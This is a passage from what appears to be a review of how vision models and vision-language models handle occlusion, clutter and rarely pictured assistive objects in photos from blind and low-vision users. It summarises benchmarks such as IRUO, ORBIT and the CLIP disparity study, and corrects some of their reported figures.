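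CompositionalNet came last at every occlusion level and lost the most points. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that IRUO's scenes and classes are too varied for it. The model stores where each part of an object should be, which suits rigid objects such as cars better than animals such as cats, whose parts move. Tins and cartons are also rigid, so the result may understate how well part-based models would recognise groceries.

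To find out how much of the drop in accuracy was avoidable, the researchers asked 20 people to classify 200 images each from a subset of 552 that excluded small and blurred pictures. They left out the answers of two people who did consistently worse than others on the same images. The rest averaged 94.7% with nothing hidden, 86.2% with up to half of the object hidden and 80.0% with more than half hidden. The best model, a Swin also trained on blended pairs of images, scored 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2%. Each level has only 184 images, so the 2.8-point gap at the highest level is about five images. Most of the model's drop in accuracy on this subset seems to come from missing information, because people's accuracy fell nearly as much.

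### Whether black boxes predict the effect of real objects

Researchers can easily cover part of an object with a black box, and they know exactly how much it hides. But in IRUO, black boxes greatly understated the effect of real occluders on Swin. When up to half of the object was hidden, Swin's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with boxes and by 14 points with real occluders. At the higher occlusion level, it fell by 10.6 points with boxes and 29.7 with real occluders.

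ViT showed the reverse. Boxes over up to half of the object cut its accuracy from 80.0% to 36.7%, while real occluders cut it only to 65.9%. DeiT, a closely related transformer, had no such drop, so the cause is probably how this particular ViT learned the task.

Part of the difference comes from the images rather than the occluders. The artificial tests reuse the images that produced the clean score, whereas the images with real occluders show other scenes, where the target may also be smaller or more blurred. On the 552-image subset, which excludes images with these other problems, Swin lost 17.4 points at the higher occlusion level instead of 29.7. The 17.4-point loss is still well above its loss from black boxes, though the two were measured on different images.

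Kassaw and colleagues argue that artificial occlusion is good enough for ranking models. They ranked models under six kinds of occlusion and used a Friedman test to check whether the rankings could be random. The test rejected randomness at both levels of occlusion, with *p* below 10⁻⁸. But five of the six kinds were artificial, and agreement among those five could largely explain the result. ViT ranked eighth of 14 under light real occlusion and last under every artificial kind. Switching from real occlusion to black boxes moved the other 13 models by at most three places. A developer could therefore use black boxes to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to estimate how often an app will fail when a hand covers the packet.

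### The shape and position of the occluder

In the MIT thesis *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*, Lu (2023) varied how much of an image was hidden and the size of the hidden pieces, from large chunks to fine pepper noise. Medium-sized pieces caused the most errors for both pretrained models and people. Medium pieces may break up an object's parts the most, since large chunks leave some parts whole and fine noise leaves a little of every part visible.

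Kassaw and colleagues hid objects behind solid grey boxes, or behind grids and slanted lines that resemble a fence or a wire dish rack. The Swin network recognised objects nearly as well as people did when boxes hid most of the object, but did much worse than people when lines hid the same amount. In a second experiment, squares of 4 pixels or less widened the gap between Swin and people more than squares of 8 pixels or more. Swin typically divides images into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. A large square covers whole patches, which the network may be able to ignore, while smaller squares disrupt many patches at once. Each experiment had only five participants, so the human scores are rough.

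Video can recover some of what an occluder with gaps hides, because different parts of the object show through as the view changes. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026) tested CLIP on one image from each of 300 sequences, with 24 labels to choose from. CLIP failed when the occluder covered more than 30% of the view. After an algorithm combined the frames, CLIP made no errors when coverage was below 90%. However, the correct label was "ape", so the test did not measure whether the method can recover details as fine as small print.

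The position of an occlusion can matter more than its area. Lu also searched for the most damaging places to cover, using two methods. One, differential evolution, combines and alters a set of candidate masks and keeps those that do the most harm. The other hides the regions that a technique called Grad-CAM estimates contributed most to a model's answer. Hiding fewer than 10% of the pixels was enough to fool the classifiers. Random placement does much less harm, as Swin lost less than a point to black boxes. A thumb on a label can still cause an error by chance, even if it hides only a small area, when it covers the one word that distinguishes two flavours.

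Lu found that fine-tuning on occluded images raised accuracy considerably, but suspects that the models came to rely on different features. Lu also tried using software to fill in the hidden pixels before classification. This helped with medium and fine patterns, but misled both models and people when the missing pieces were large. On a food label, the software could fill a large gap with an invented word.

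### Vision-language models

Early results for VLMs were mixed. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) blanked out patches, as Naseer and colleagues had, and found that VLMs still did relatively well. Qiu and Di (2024), who proposed their own model in *OCC-MLLM*, said that the best existing models described occluded objects poorly. In the IRUO results, most models handled occlusion by blank patches much better than occlusion by real objects, which suggests one explanation for the difference.

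*Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 22 VLMs answered 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 photos. The researchers had pasted a computer-generated object into each photo, and this object might or might not cover the target. The table below shows four of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the 22, and the other three also captioned the product photos in Garg and colleagues' test.

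| Task | Chance | Molmo 72B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether one named object partly covers another | 50.0% | 63.2% | 73.1% | 82.1% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Say whether an object is partly hidden | 50.0% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 76.9% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Choose the right description of the whole object | 25.0% | 54.4% | 51.1% | 59.2% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
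| Reason about the hidden part, such as a lorry's total number of tyres | 25.0% | 45.1% | 37.4% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| Estimate the share hidden, in bands of 5% | 25.0% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 30.9% | 32.5% | 79.0% |
| Average | 35.0% | 51.6% | 53.7% | 59.6% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

Many of the 22 models that Liu and colleagues tested were close to chance at detecting whether an object was partly hidden, and most tended to miss occlusion. An assistive app cannot prompt the user to move a thumb covering the object if its model does not detect the thumb. Average accuracy at choosing the right description fell from 57.3% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least two fifths were. Extended reasoning before the answer added about five points to the overall scores of the three models tested with and without it.

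The human scores come from only three volunteers, who answered 500 questions each. The questions also name the target, so they do not test whether a model can identify it. Identification is a simpler task, and *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which VLMs classified single occluded objects with high accuracy.

One benchmark tests counting under occlusion. Each image shows objects in a regular pattern, such as bread rolls in a grid, with a black box over some of them. The model must work out how the pattern continues and give the total. The error for each image is the difference between the true count and the model's answer, divided by their sum. GPT-4o counted 23 bottle caps where there were 19, an error of 4/42, or 9.5%.

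On real photos, GPT-4o's average error was 13.34% with everything visible and 14.75% with the box, so most of its error came from counting rather than occlusion. Qwen2-VL's error rose from 18.96% to 29.33%, and the average over four models rose from 21.09% to 27.37%. People had an error of 3.79% on a sample of the photos with the box. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that by August 2026, leading VLMs often matched or beat specialised counting systems when prompted to locate each item first. It also cites evidence that VLMs are overconfident in their counts.

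Objects that are completely out of sight remain much harder. In *SceneFunRI*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish hidden objects that leave a clue, such as the shadow of a person behind a wall, from those that leave none. Their 855 tasks use objects that leave no clue. A model has to work out where the object must be from the instruction and the visible furniture, then mark the place with a box. The answer is correct if the box contains the whole object and covers less than a quarter of the image.

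Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 15.20% of the tasks and people in 66.43%. The scoring rule heavily penalises a tight box that narrowly misses, but Gemini's boxes were also, on average, about twice as far from the target as people's. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 7.95% to 16.84% but slightly lowered Gemma 3 27B's. Gemini 3 Flash is the newest Google model in these tests, but Google has since released later versions, so the size of the remaining gap between current assistants and people is uncertain.

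### How little comes from assistive photos

None of these benchmarks uses photos taken by blind people. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) provides the closest evidence. It introduced VizWiz-Classification, which contains 8,900 VizWiz photos with object labels from ImageNet. Of the 7,147 photos that also have quality labels, only 169 (2.4%) are labelled as obscured. With so few photos, a measured accuracy of about 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 7.5 percentage points either way.

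VizWiz-Classification is probably missing the worst obstructions. Bafghi and Gurari kept only photos in which people had already identified an object, so photos ruined by a finger would rarely have qualified. Obstructions appeared in 3.6% of the larger VizWiz collection that Chiu and colleagues labelled. Excluding unrecognisable photos would lower that to about 2.5%, close to the share in VizWiz-Classification.

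The obstruction label is for unintended objects, so crowdworkers may not have ticked it for a hand holding up a packet, even when the fingers covered the name. To measure how much this reduces a model's accuracy, researchers would need photos of the same packet with the name covered and uncovered, and VizWiz was not designed to provide such pairs.

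## Clutter: finding the intended object among others

A model shown a photo of a crowded spice cupboard may answer "paprika" when the cook is looking for black pepper, even if the pepper is clearly visible. "Pepper", "paprika" and "spice rack" are all correct labels for the photo, and only the cook knows which one would help. Some standard test images are similarly ambiguous. According to *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023), most photos in ImageNet-A, a set of web images that classifiers tend to get wrong, have no obvious main object.

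Many classifiers make this harder by summarising the whole picture before they choose a category. The network computes features at every position and averages them into one list of numbers, called a feature vector or embedding. If the pepper jar fills a tenth of the picture, roughly nine tenths of the average comes from the other jars, the shelf and the wall. When a thumb covers a jar's label, a second photo can restore the missing information. A cluttered photo already contains the information, but the average doesn't record which features came from which jar.

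### Teaching a system one person's objects

Users often want a particular object, such as their own keys on a hall table where the whole family leaves theirs. A general recogniser can at best label them "keys". A teachable object recogniser lets users add a label for their own object by filming it a few times.

In the basic system described in *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021), developers first train a model on many people's objects, either to recognise those objects or to learn new ones from a few examples. A user then films and names each of their own objects. When the user later points the phone at a scene, the system gives one of the taught names for every frame, even when none of the objects is in view. *ORBIT* leaves this problem to future research.

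### How prototype classification works

The simplest common method is prototype classification. A network *f* turns each example frame *x* into an embedding *f*(*x*). For each object *k*, the system averages the embeddings of its *N*ₖ example frames, and this average is the object's prototype:

*c*ₖ = (1 / *N*ₖ) × Σ *f*(*x*ₙ), summed over the example frames of object *k*

The system then embeds each new frame and picks the object with the nearest prototype:

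answer = the *k* with the smallest ‖*f*(*x*) − *c*ₖ‖²

The network itself does not change, so learning a new object takes a single pass over the example frames.

Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which measure key-like, wallet-like and mug-like features. An object that fills the frame scores 9 on its own feature. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.) A user films their keys three times, but a mug appears in two of the shots. The embeddings are (9, 0, 0), (6, 0, 3) and (3, 0, 6), so the prototype for the keys is their average, (6, 0, 3). The user films the wallet on a bare table, and its prototype is (0, 9, 0).

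Later the user points the phone at the wallet, which lies beside a large mug. The embedding of this frame is (0, 3, 6).

- Squared distance to the keys: (0 − 6)² + (3 − 0)² + (6 − 3)² = 54
- Squared distance to the wallet: (0 − 0)² + (3 − 9)² + (6 − 0)² = 72

The system outputs "keys", although there are no keys in the picture. With a clean prototype of (9, 0, 0), the distance to the keys would have been 126 and the output would have been "wallet".

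Even with clean examples, the system can pick the wrong object when the frame contains more than one. If the keys lie next to the wallet and take up two thirds of the frame, the embedding is (6, 3, 0). This is closer to the clean prototype for the keys (squared distance 18) than to the one for the wallet (72), even if the user meant the wallet.

### The ORBIT dataset

For ORBIT, 77 blind and low-vision people recorded 3,822 videos of 486 objects on their phones. The objects include wallets, guide canes and Braille readers, and some labels are as specific as "Apple TV remote" and "Virgin remote". The object appears alone in 2,996 clean videos and among other items in a realistic scene in 826 clutter videos. Massiceti and colleagues asked for videos instead of photos because they expected a moving camera to catch the object in at least some frames.

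Four methods were trained on videos from 44 users and tested on videos from 17 others, who had 158 objects in total. Each method learned a test user's objects from clean videos, then had to name them in other clean videos or in clutter videos. With about nine objects per user, random guessing would be right roughly 11% of the time.

ProtoNets is the prototype method. CNAPs uses a second network to generate the classifier's settings from the examples. MAML starts from a network trained to learn a new task in a few adjustments, here 15. FineTuner keeps the feature network fixed and makes 50 adjustments to the final layer.

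Frame accuracy is the share of frames labeled correctly. Video accuracy is the share of videos whose most frequent label is correct.

| Method | Frame accuracy, clean | Frame accuracy, clutter | Video accuracy, clean | Video accuracy, clutter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoNets | 65.2% | 50.3% | 81.9% | 59.9% |
| CNAPs | 66.2% | 51.5% | 79.6% | 59.5% |
| MAML | 70.6% | 51.7% | 80.9% | 57.9% |
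| FineTuner | 69.5% | 53.7% | 79.7% | 63.1% |

The paper describes the drop as 10 to 15 points, but its results show a loss of 15 to 19 points in frame accuracy and 17 to 23 in video accuracy. For ProtoNets, frames to recognition, the share of the video that passes before the first correct answer, rose from 7.6% to 14.9%, or a little over two seconds of an average clutter video.

Framing explains little of the loss, since the target was in the picture for about 95% of the average clutter video and a perfect system could have reached 95.3%. The loss reflects distribution shift as well as clutter, because the methods learned from videos of an object on its own and were then tested on videos of it in an everyday scene, where the background, lighting and distance could also differ.

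The averages also hide large differences between people. For some test users, ProtoNets' frame accuracy on clutter videos was as low as 25%.

### What later methods gained

The 2021 methods processed each frame at 84 × 84 pixels. An object that fills a tenth of such a frame has about 700 pixels, too few to show most lettering. Larger frames need more memory during training. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) reduces this need by running all the example frames through the network but computing training corrections from a random few. With frames of 224 × 224 pixels, ProtoNets' frame accuracy on clutter videos rose from 50.3% to 61.4%, and to 66.3% with a newer feature network, EfficientNet-B0.

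These changes helped on clean videos too, so the gap between clean and cluttered videos barely closed. FineTuner, for example, rose from 69.5% to 78.1% on clean videos and from 53.7% to 63.1% on cluttered ones, which narrowed the gap from 16 points to 15. The researchers suggested that cluttered scenes may require object detection or some other way of directing the model's attention. ProtoNets had the practical advantage of learning a user's objects in under two seconds, while FineTuner took 140.

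*Improving ProtoNet for Few-Shot Video Object Recognition* (Gu, Chi and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry in a 2022 competition on ORBIT, which reached 71.7% frame accuracy on clutter videos. The team started from a ProtoNets system that scored 66.3% and improved its prototypes. An extra transformer layer, which adjusts a user's prototypes in relation to one another and pushes similar ones apart, added 2.9 points. Sampling clips evenly from each video added 1.5, and training on altered copies of the clips added 0.9. The team also used an edge detector to discard example clips in which most frames looked empty, which added only 0.1. This method can't distinguish a frame that contains the target from one full of other objects.

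Better accuracy on clean videos does not always mean much better accuracy on cluttered ones. The method in *Contextual Squeeze-and-Excitation for Efficient Few-Shot Image Classification* (2022) beat FineTuner by 2 points of frame accuracy on clean videos but only marginally on cluttered ones. These scores may not be directly comparable with more recent ones, because ORBIT's maintainers changed the testing protocol in December 2022, according to a copy of the project's code page on Ecosyste.ms.

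### Checking training photos without seeing them

A sighted person who trained a system to recognize their keys could look through the training photos and delete any that also show a mug. Hong, Gandhi and colleagues (2022), in *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers*, tested whether spoken descriptions could give blind people similar control. Their iPhone app, MYCam, has the user take 30 photos of each object. After each photo, it warns the user if the object seems too small or cropped, the photo is blurred or a hand is visible. At the end of the set, it reports how much the photos vary in the object's size, the side shown and the background. The user can then keep the set or retake all 30.

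In their homes, twelve blind people taught the app to recognize three bags of snacks (Fritos, Cheetos and Lays) that had the same size and texture and almost the same weight. The researchers watched through a laptop and through smart glasses that each participant wore.

The descriptions were unreliable. Their correlation with a researcher's labels ranged from 0.23 to 0.57, and one participant lost confidence in the app when it reported a hand that he knew was not in the photo. Participants still improved, cropping the bag in 56% of their first photos and 37% of their ninetieth. Backgrounds and viewing angles also varied significantly more from one set to the next. Since nobody trained the app without descriptions, practice may account for part of the improvement.

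Five people retook at least one set. By the app's estimates, the retaken sets had fewer cropped photos (15.8 out of 30, down from 19.5) and showed more sides of the bag, but their backgrounds varied less. That could be a drawback in a cluttered room, because if every photo of the Fritos includes the same tablecloth, a model may learn the tablecloth as part of the object.

The finished models were right on 65% of their owners' test photos, compared with 33% for guessing. They scored 51% on test photos pooled from all 12 participants. Some individual scores are based on very few photos, only three for one participant. Of the five people who retook a set, four had models that did better on the pooled photos afterwards.

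A set of photos took 144 seconds on average, compared with 65 in an earlier study without descriptions, and seven participants found taking 30 photos tedious. Ten of the 12 found the descriptions useful, but one pointed out that he could not tell from "cropped" which way to move the camera. Most had encountered recognition errors by the end, and half did not agree that they had a good sense of what caused them.

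People also work around clutter when using a recogniser they have already trained. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) asked 12 BLV people to identify a recogniser's mistakes. Participants varied the viewpoint, background and object size in their photos. Putting a packet on a bare table removes the clutter without changing the model, but the user must find the packet first.

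### Detection, cropping and segmentation

Software can also separate the target from its surroundings before recognition. A detector needs a fixed list or a written description of the kinds of object to find, and in a spice cupboard it may return 20 boxes all labelled "jar". Cropping needs a location, which could come from one of those boxes, a pointing finger or the assumption that the target is centred in the picture. That assumption is risky when the photographer cannot see the screen. Segmentation can remove a neighbouring jar that overlaps the target's box, but it also needs a category or a hint, such as a point on the object.

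In the earlier example, a crop around the wallet changes the embedding from (0, 3, 6) to (0, 9, 0), which is the wallet's prototype, so the contaminated prototype for the keys no longer affects the answer. But a bad crop can remove the only evidence for the right answer. A crop around the mug excludes the wallet and gives (0, 0, 9), and the system again answers "keys".

One solution is to compare each candidate object with the user's own examples. *RoboFind* (2026) does this with a four-legged robot. The user names an object, such as a mug, and records four phone videos of it with on-screen and augmented-reality guidance. The system stores the object's category and a set of reference views. When the user asks for the mug, the robot searches for objects in that category, walks up to a candidate, and checks it against the reference views to decide whether it is the user's. If it doesn't match,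 the robot resumes the search.

Tests on other robots give some idea of how much removing clutter can help, although none involved disabled users. In *LENS* (2026), a language model selects the objects that matter for a task, and the software simplifies the rest of the scene. On simulated tabletop tasks with bowls, extra bowls lowered the robot's success rate from 85% to 50%, and simplification raised it to 69%. However, the simulator supplied the exact outline of every object, which an app in a real kitchen would not have. *LENS* used these outlines because detectors that work from written descriptions were unreliable on the simulated images.

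Removing the other objects from view can also hurt performance. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) reports that masking up to 18 distracting objects prevented a collapse in performance when those objects were easy to confuse with the target. But when the task was to put a carrot on a plate, masking consistently made the robot worse. The researchers suspect that the other objects provided useful context. Similarly, a jar with a half-legible label may be easier to identify in a row of spices than on its own.

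### Vision-language models in crowded scenes

A VLM usually keeps features from many parts of the image instead of one average, and the user's question can indicate which object matters. In principle, the model could ignore the paprika when asked about the pepper. Its success depends a good deal on what the other objects look like.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of visual search, as *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) explains. In feature search, one property sets the target apart, like a red lid among white ones, and people find it almost as fast among many objects as among a few. In conjunction search, only a combination of properties sets the target apart, like a tall jar with a red lid among short jars with red lids and tall jars with white ones, and people take longer as the number of objects grows.

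*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in the accuracy of VLMs. In feature search, the main models tested made no errors, regardless of the number of distractors. In conjunction search, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. The paper attributes this to the models' trouble keeping track of which properties belong to which object. Similarity between distractors and targets also affects counting. *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025) found that when models had to count large magenta circles, large red circles lowered their accuracy more than small red stars did.

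In another search test, models had to say whether a target was present among 20 to 50 shapes. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports that simpler models tend to answer "no" by default, so they score well when the target is absent. Such a model would often wrongly tell someone that their keys are not on the table. Adding a visual structure to the image raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on three-dimensional scenes from 0.80 to 0.86.

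A model may identify the right object and still answer incorrectly because of the others around it. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, gave three open VLMs a question about one image along with several irrelevant images. Accuracy fell even when the model correctly identified the image that the question was about. By blocking selected connections in one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, they traced part of the interference to the middle layers, where information from the irrelevant images reaches the words of the question. A training method that reduced this flow raised accuracy with five irrelevant images by an average of 16 points. These results may not apply to clutter within a single image, such as jars on a shelf, because the study used separate images.

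Longer reasoning is not a reliable warning sign either. In text-only tests, irrelevant information tends to make reasoning models write more before they answer, but *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that visual distractors lowered accuracy without much change in reasoning length.

All these tests used artificial scenes or adapted benchmarks. Karamolegkou and colleagues wrote 882 questions about 98 of ORBIT's clutter videos. Seven open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered them, and another language model graded the answers. The best score was 78.2% on questions about properties such as colour and number, and 64.1% on questions about where things were.

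A third of the questions were about something the video did not show, and no model scored above 17.7% on these. For example, when asked what was written on a parcel, one model answered "Amazon", although the video did not show enough to tell. Telling the models to answer "Not enough information" where appropriate helped, but most still scored 50% or less, and two began to refuse questions they could have answered.

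The scoring may exaggerate this weakness. The instructions for writing the questions included "Is there an X in the image?" as an example, with "not enough information" as the only correct answer. If the video clearly shows a table with no keys on it, "no" is more useful to someone looking for their keys, but the grader may have marked it wrong.

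## Objects and descriptions that training data rarely contain

A Braille notetaker is a portable computer with Braille keys. A model can misidentify the device even in a sharp, well-framed photo of one on a bare table, because few of its training images showed one with a caption naming it. This is a distribution shift in content rather than in image quality.

If hardly any training captions contain "Braille notetaker", CLIP barely learns to link those words with pictures of the device. It may then match a photo of a notetaker more closely to "keyboard" and choose that label.

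### An equal test on four sets of images

*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti et al., 2024) provides the main evidence. It reports tests of 25 versions of CLIP, trained on between 1.4 million and 3.8 billion captioned images. These models are now old, so their scores don't measure how current assistants perform.

The researchers compared two sets of images from BLV users, ORBIT and VizWiz-Classification, with two sets from the photo site Flickr, MS-COCO and Open Images. MS-COCO has 80 categories and Open Images about 20,600, and a longer list gives a model more wrong answers to choose from. To make the comparison fair, they drew 20 categories at random from one dataset, took 100 images of each and had CLIP choose among the 20 names, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. They repeated this with new draws, using 80,000 to 100,000 images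 per dataset.

CLIP's accuracy averaged 15 points lower on images from blind and low-vision users (51.5%) than on web images (66.5%). The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the largest model to 22.8 for a small model with 14 million training images.

The test equalises the number of labels but not their difficulty. ORBIT's users typed its labels, which include "remote control", "tv remote" and "virgin remote control", and misspellings such as "my braille displat". A draw with two remotes has two nearly right answers, so the labels may account for some of the gap.

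### Assistive objects against everyday ones

The researchers then sorted ORBIT's objects into those that assist BLV people, which they called disability objects, and the rest. In each 20-way task, CLIP had to pick the target's name from a list that also named 19 everyday objects of different kinds. The target was a disability object in half the tasks and an everyday object in the other half.

In clean scenes, CLIP recognised 41.8% of the assistive objects and 58.9% of the others. In clutter, the figures were 25.8% and 50.9%. CLIP recognised even fewer of the objects that only blind or low-vision people use, at 36.5% in clean scenes and 22.6% in clutter. Braille notetakers, talking-book players and liquid level indicators were among the objects it recognised least often.

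In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, the gap between assistive and everyday objects is 17.1 points in clean scenes and 25.1 in clutter, so clutter widened it by 8 points. The paper's text instead gives the clean gap as 21.1, which is the average of the two, and reports that clutter widened it by 3 to 4 points. The paper's table gives 17.1 for clean scenes, and a breakdown by training set size in the supplement also averages to 17.1 and 25.1, so those are the correct figures.

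The sorting was inconsistent in places. The assistive list includes ordinary glasses and an inhaler, while the everyday list includes two white canes, one of them misspelled as "white came".

### The effect of each image flaw

Photos from BLV users also have more flaws than web photos. The table shows the marginal effect of each flaw in percentage points, estimated with logistic regression and averaged over the 25 models.

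| Flaw | ORBIT, clean videos | VizWiz-Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Rotation or unusual viewpoint | −9 | −8 |
| Occlusion | −9 | −14 |
| Bad lighting | −23 | −3 if too bright, −5 if too dark |
| Framing error | +4 | −1 |

The paper gives a single figure of 8 points for lighting on VizWiz-Classification. This appears to be the sum of the supplement's separate effects for too-bright and too-dark photos, so it would apply only to a photo that is both.

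Framing errors seemed to help on ORBIT because of how people filmed. Their instructions were to start with the camera close to the object and then move it away. The early frames cut off part of the object but show the rest of it large, which makes it easier to recognise. The regression has no variable for the object's size, so its estimate for framing errors includes the benefit of the close view.

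Blur lowered CLIP's score on VizWiz-Classification by only one point, whereas it was the most damaging flaw for GPT-4.1 on product photos. This is probably because CLIP only had to name a general category, which can remain recognisable when blur makes the small print unreadable.

Some of these estimates are less reliable than they appear. The VizWiz occlusion figure is based on 142 photos. The regression on ORBIT treats its 93,698 video frames as independent, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

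Most image flaws reduced CLIP's accuracy no more for objects that only blind or low-vision (BLV) people use than for other objects. The exception was bad lighting, which reduced accuracy by about 16 points more for BLV objects, though only 205 frames showed such an object in bad light. Even in images without flaws, CLIP was 29 points less accurate on BLV objects than on others, so better photos would not close the gap.

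### How often captions name these objects

To look for a cause, the researchers searched the captions in three large training sets, LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B, using 222 terms for assistive objects and 312 for everyday ones. In LAION-2B, assistive terms averaged about 320 matches each and everyday terms averaged 4,968, a ratio of 15.6. The ratios for the other two sets were 16.8 and 16.5.

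Most assistive objects are rarer than the average suggests. In LAION-2B, 68,169 of the 70,939 assistive matches came from the terms for glasses. These terms included "glass" and "frame", which could also match a wine glass or a picture frame. Guide canes had 79 matches, Braille readers 8 and liquid level indicators 5. Without the terms for glasses, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 370.

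The paper's search also probably counted each distinct phrase once, however often it occurred. "Car" and "vehicle" together have only 84,568 matches in LAION-2B's 2.3 billion captions, while the word "image" occurs 69.7 million times. If the search left out repeats, the true ratio of mentions could be higher or lower than 16.

### Colour and material

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people often describe objects by touch, so a user may ask for the "plastic cup" where a sighted person would say "yellow mug". In the 20-way test on 208 ORBIT objects, CLIP was 7.1 percentage points more accurate when the descriptions gave an object's colour than when they gave its material. In clean scenes, adding the material to an object's name slightly weakened the match between the text and the picture.

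Captions in the three training sets mention colours about four times as often as materials, which may explain part of the difference. But a photo often doesn't show whether a mug is plastic or ceramic, so some of the difference would probably remain even with balanced captions.

### Detectors and image generators built on CLIP

Microsoft's *Insights into the Challenges and Opportunities of Large Multi-Modal Models*, a 2024 talk about the study, reports that CLIP has been downloaded 75 million times and that developers very often use it as a component of other models. The researchers tested three of these models on the five best-recognised and five worst-recognised objects of each type.

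OWL-ViT draws a box around an object that the user names. It found six of the ten everyday objects in all nine test images, but only three of the ten assistive ones. Its confidence in correct boxes was about five times lower for assistive objects, so an app that hides low-confidence results would hide more of the correct boxes for these objects. CLIPSeg, which marks an object's pixels, had confidence scores about half as high for assistive objects as for everyday ones.

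Human judges accepted 74 of the 80 pictures of everyday objects that the text-to-image model DALL-E 2 generated, but only 18 of its 80 pictures of assistive objects. For "guide cane" it generated walking sticks, and for the "Victor Reader Stream", a talking-book player, it generated books or rivers. A developer could not have used these pictures to fill the gap in the training data. The sample was small, and its ten assistive objects included two guide canes and two liquid level indicators.

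### Five pictures instead of a name

One kind of remedy tried was to add a description of each object, written by GPT-4, to its name. The other dropped the names and used prototype classification, with five example images of each object.

| Method | Assistive, clean | Everyday, clean | Gap | Assistive, clutter | Everyday, clutter | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name only | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 |
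| GPT-4 descriptions, version A | 48.3% | 57.0% | 8.7 | 32.1% | 50.2% | 18.1 |
| GPT-4 descriptions, version B | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 | 34.2% | 49.4% | 15.2 |
| Five example images | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 |

Prototype classification uses CLIP's image network but not its text network, so the jump from 41.8% to 86.2% helps to locate the fault. The image network could evidently already distinguish a Braille notetaker from a keyboard, and CLIP mostly lacked the link between the device and its name.

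In clutter, five examples raised accuracy a good deal but left a gap of 14.6 points, and using up to 40 examples did not close it. The averaging problem from the spice cupboard also applies here, but it does not explain why assistive objects are affected more, and the study did not test any explanation.

Each object in ORBIT belongs to one person, such as their own cane or mug, so the five-example result applies best to apps that users can teach to recognise their own things. It does not show that a model could learn to recognise every cane from five pictures of one.

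### Whether more web data would close the gap

In the CLIP study, larger training sets raised accuracy on both kinds of object but did little to close the gap between them. In clean scenes, the gap was 15.7 points for models trained on fewer than 100 million images and 14.5 points for those trained on at least a billion. In cluttered scenes, it was 20.3 and 26.2 points respectively. One reason may be that larger sets contain more repetition. LAION-2B has about seven times as many noun phrases as LAION-400M, but fewer than four times as many distinct ones.

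Larger training sets made the five examples more useful, because more data improved the image network even when the model did not learn the objects' names from it. The gap on clean images fell from 4.6 points for the smallest training sets to under half a point for the largest, and the gap on cluttered images fell from 18.5 to 12.3 points.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, on 1, 10 or 100 billion image-text pairs. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so those with smaller datasets went through the same images repeatedly. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on standard benchmarks. The paper reports larger gains on images from a wider range of countries and in languages with little text on the web, such as Telugu.

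On varied images, tenfold more training data mostly improved models' ability to work out where a photo came from, which matters little to someone trying to identify a tin. On Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household items from around the world, the largest model's accuracy at this task rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. Its accuracy at naming the item rose only from 51.4% to 52.6%, and from 95.1% to 95.2% on GeoDE, a similar collection. None of the benchmarks tested assistive objects, but adding tenfold more data seems an inefficient way to teach a model the names of uncommon things.

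Deliberately selecting training data helped more. Wang and colleagues raised the share of seven rare languages to 1% each, which improved results in those languages with little effect on the others. They also found that a common quality filter, which discards image-caption pairs that CLIP scores as poor matches, reduced cultural diversity. The filter would plausibly also discard correct captions of Braille notetakers, because CLIP matches them to their images poorly, but nobody seems to have tested this.

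### Vision-language models and assistive objects

In 2025, Karamolegkou and colleagues tested seven open vision-language models on 1,036 ORBIT clips. The models scored 52.2% to 69.8% on everyday objects, but only 20.8% to 44.2% on assistive ones. MiniCPM-V 2.6 had the smallest gap, at 20.9 percentage points, and VideoChat-Flash had the largest, at 35.2.

These scores are not comparable with CLIP's, because the VLMs had to name the object without a list of options and a language model graded their answers on a three-point scale that allowed partial credit. The gap still appeared in all seven models, so replacing CLIP's list of labels with free text did not remove it. The test did not include the proprietary models that run Be My AI and similar tools.

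### Other languages and cultures

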